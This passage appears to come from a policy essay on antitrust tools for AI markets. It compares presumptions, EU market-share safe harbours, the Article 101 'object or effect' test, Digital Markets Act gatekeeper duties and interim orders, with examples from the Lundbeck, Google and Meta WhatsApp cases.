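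A drug can sell for decades, so a ten-year case about it may still matter to patients when it ends. A case about a delayed AI model would end long after everybody had stopped using the model. A presumption would help because the developers hold the documents about why they waited, and they would have to produce them at once. Its weakness would be its trigger, because if that depended on market share, the parties would spend the first year arguing about the share, and the figure would be out of date when they finished. A trigger based on conduct, such as a private exchange of release dates, would last longer because it does not depend on which developer is currently ahead. But it would also catch some harmless conversations, and cautious lawyers would forbid others.

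### Safe harbours by market share

A safe harbour does the opposite, as the American agencies' 20% zone did until they withdrew it in 2024. The European Union's version, the most developed, exempts most vertical agreements if neither party has more than 30% of its market and the agreement contains none of a short list of serious restrictions, such as fixed resale prices. Companies calculate their shares from the previous calendar year's figures, and a company that outgrows the limit keeps the exemption for two more calendar years.

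This would suit a start-up that wants an exclusive deal with a small cloud provider, because its lawyer could tell in an afternoon whether the deal qualified. The limit would produce odd results for the leading developers. OpenAI's estimated share of large companies' use halved to 25% in eighteen months, so an exclusive contract could move from outside the harbour to inside it without any change in its terms. A developer that passed 30% in March 2026 would be protected until the end of 2028, through several generations of models. A shorter grace period would track the market better, but it would make the harbour useless for a data-centre contract that has to last ten years for anyone to fund the building.

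### Object and effect in Europe

Article 101 of the EU treaty forbids agreements that have the "object or effect" of restricting competition. If an agreement restricts competition by object, the European Commission does not have to prove that it harmed anyone. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in *Cartes Bancaires* (2014) that this category covers only agreements that are harmful enough by their nature, judged from their terms, aims and context. For all others, the Commission has to prove effects on competition.

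This looks like the American split between per se bans and the rule of reason, but European defendants have a further defence. Even a restriction by object is lawful if the companies prove that it improves production or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition. So four developers that agreed to slow down could still present evidence about safety. They would have difficulty relying on benefits to people other than their customers, because under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, benefits to the wider public count only when the customers in the market substantially overlap with the people who gain, or are part of the same group.

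The European approach also changes how much proof a case needs. European courts treat payments to delay cheaper medicines, the practice in *Actavis*, as a restriction by object. That simplified the case against the Danish company Lundbeck, but the case was still slow. Lundbeck made its agreements in 2002, the Commission fined it in 2013, and the Court of Justice rejected its last appeal in 2021. The Commission's decision on the carmakers' exhaust-fluid cartel came almost seven years after the cartel had ended, even though the companies settled. Finding the agreement, gathering documents and hearing appeals took most of the time in these cases, and a simpler test does little to shorten those steps. If competitors announced their pact in public, as the subscribers allege in *Buist*, nobody would have to find the agreement, and treating it as a restriction by object would save more time.

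### Fixed duties under the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on the largest platforms, called gatekeepers. These duties require no proof of harm and have applied since March 2024. That month the Commission opened cases against Apple over its app store and Meta over its use of personal data, and thirteen months later it fined them €500 million and €200 million. Mehta took almost four years to find Google liable.

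The Act also requires one of Mehta's remedies, without anyone having to prove again that Google's contracts harmed competition. It obliges a gatekeeper's search engine to share data about searches with rivals. But officials still needed to settle the details, and in January 2026, almost two years after the duty began, the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must share the data and whether makers of AI chatbots qualify to receive it.

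Fixed duties work worst when a new kind of company appears. The EU's Digital Markets Act presumes that a service is a gatekeeper only if it has had enough users in each of the last three financial years. ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, so it could not have met that condition before the end of 2025, however many Europeans used it. The Commission can designate a company sooner after an investigation, but that brings back some of the factual disputes. The 2026 review left the Act unchanged for AI, so chatbots still have to fit into older categories such as search engines and virtual assistants. The three-year test protects small companies from sudden regulation, but in AI it could mean that a leading company is designated only when it is already falling behind.

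The dispute over WhatsApp shows a second gap. In October 2025 Meta, which owns WhatsApp, changed its terms for businesses so that companies whose main product is a general AI chatbot could no longer offer it there, while Meta's own assistant stayed. WhatsApp was already a gatekeeper service, but the Act's special duties for messaging concern links with other messaging services, and the Commission instead opened an ordinary abuse-of-dominance case in December 2025. Later that month, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms. In February 2026 the Commission told Meta that it intended to impose interim measures, which are temporary orders to prevent serious harm while a case continues. In March Meta offered rivals access in Europe for a fee.

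The Commission returned to case-by-case judgment when the list of duties did not clearly fit, and it moved from opening the case to a formal warning in about ten weeks. An interim order requires only a provisional finding of a violation and a risk of serious and irreparable damage. American judges can grant a preliminary injunction on a similar basis, and Carrier's counts leave out most of these rulings. For a restraint on a model that will be obsolete in a year, such an order may be the only one that comes in time. But judges would be acting on limited evidence and would sometimes be wrong. If two small developers had pooled their chips for one training run, a mistaken six-month order could end their project, just as a permanent ban would.
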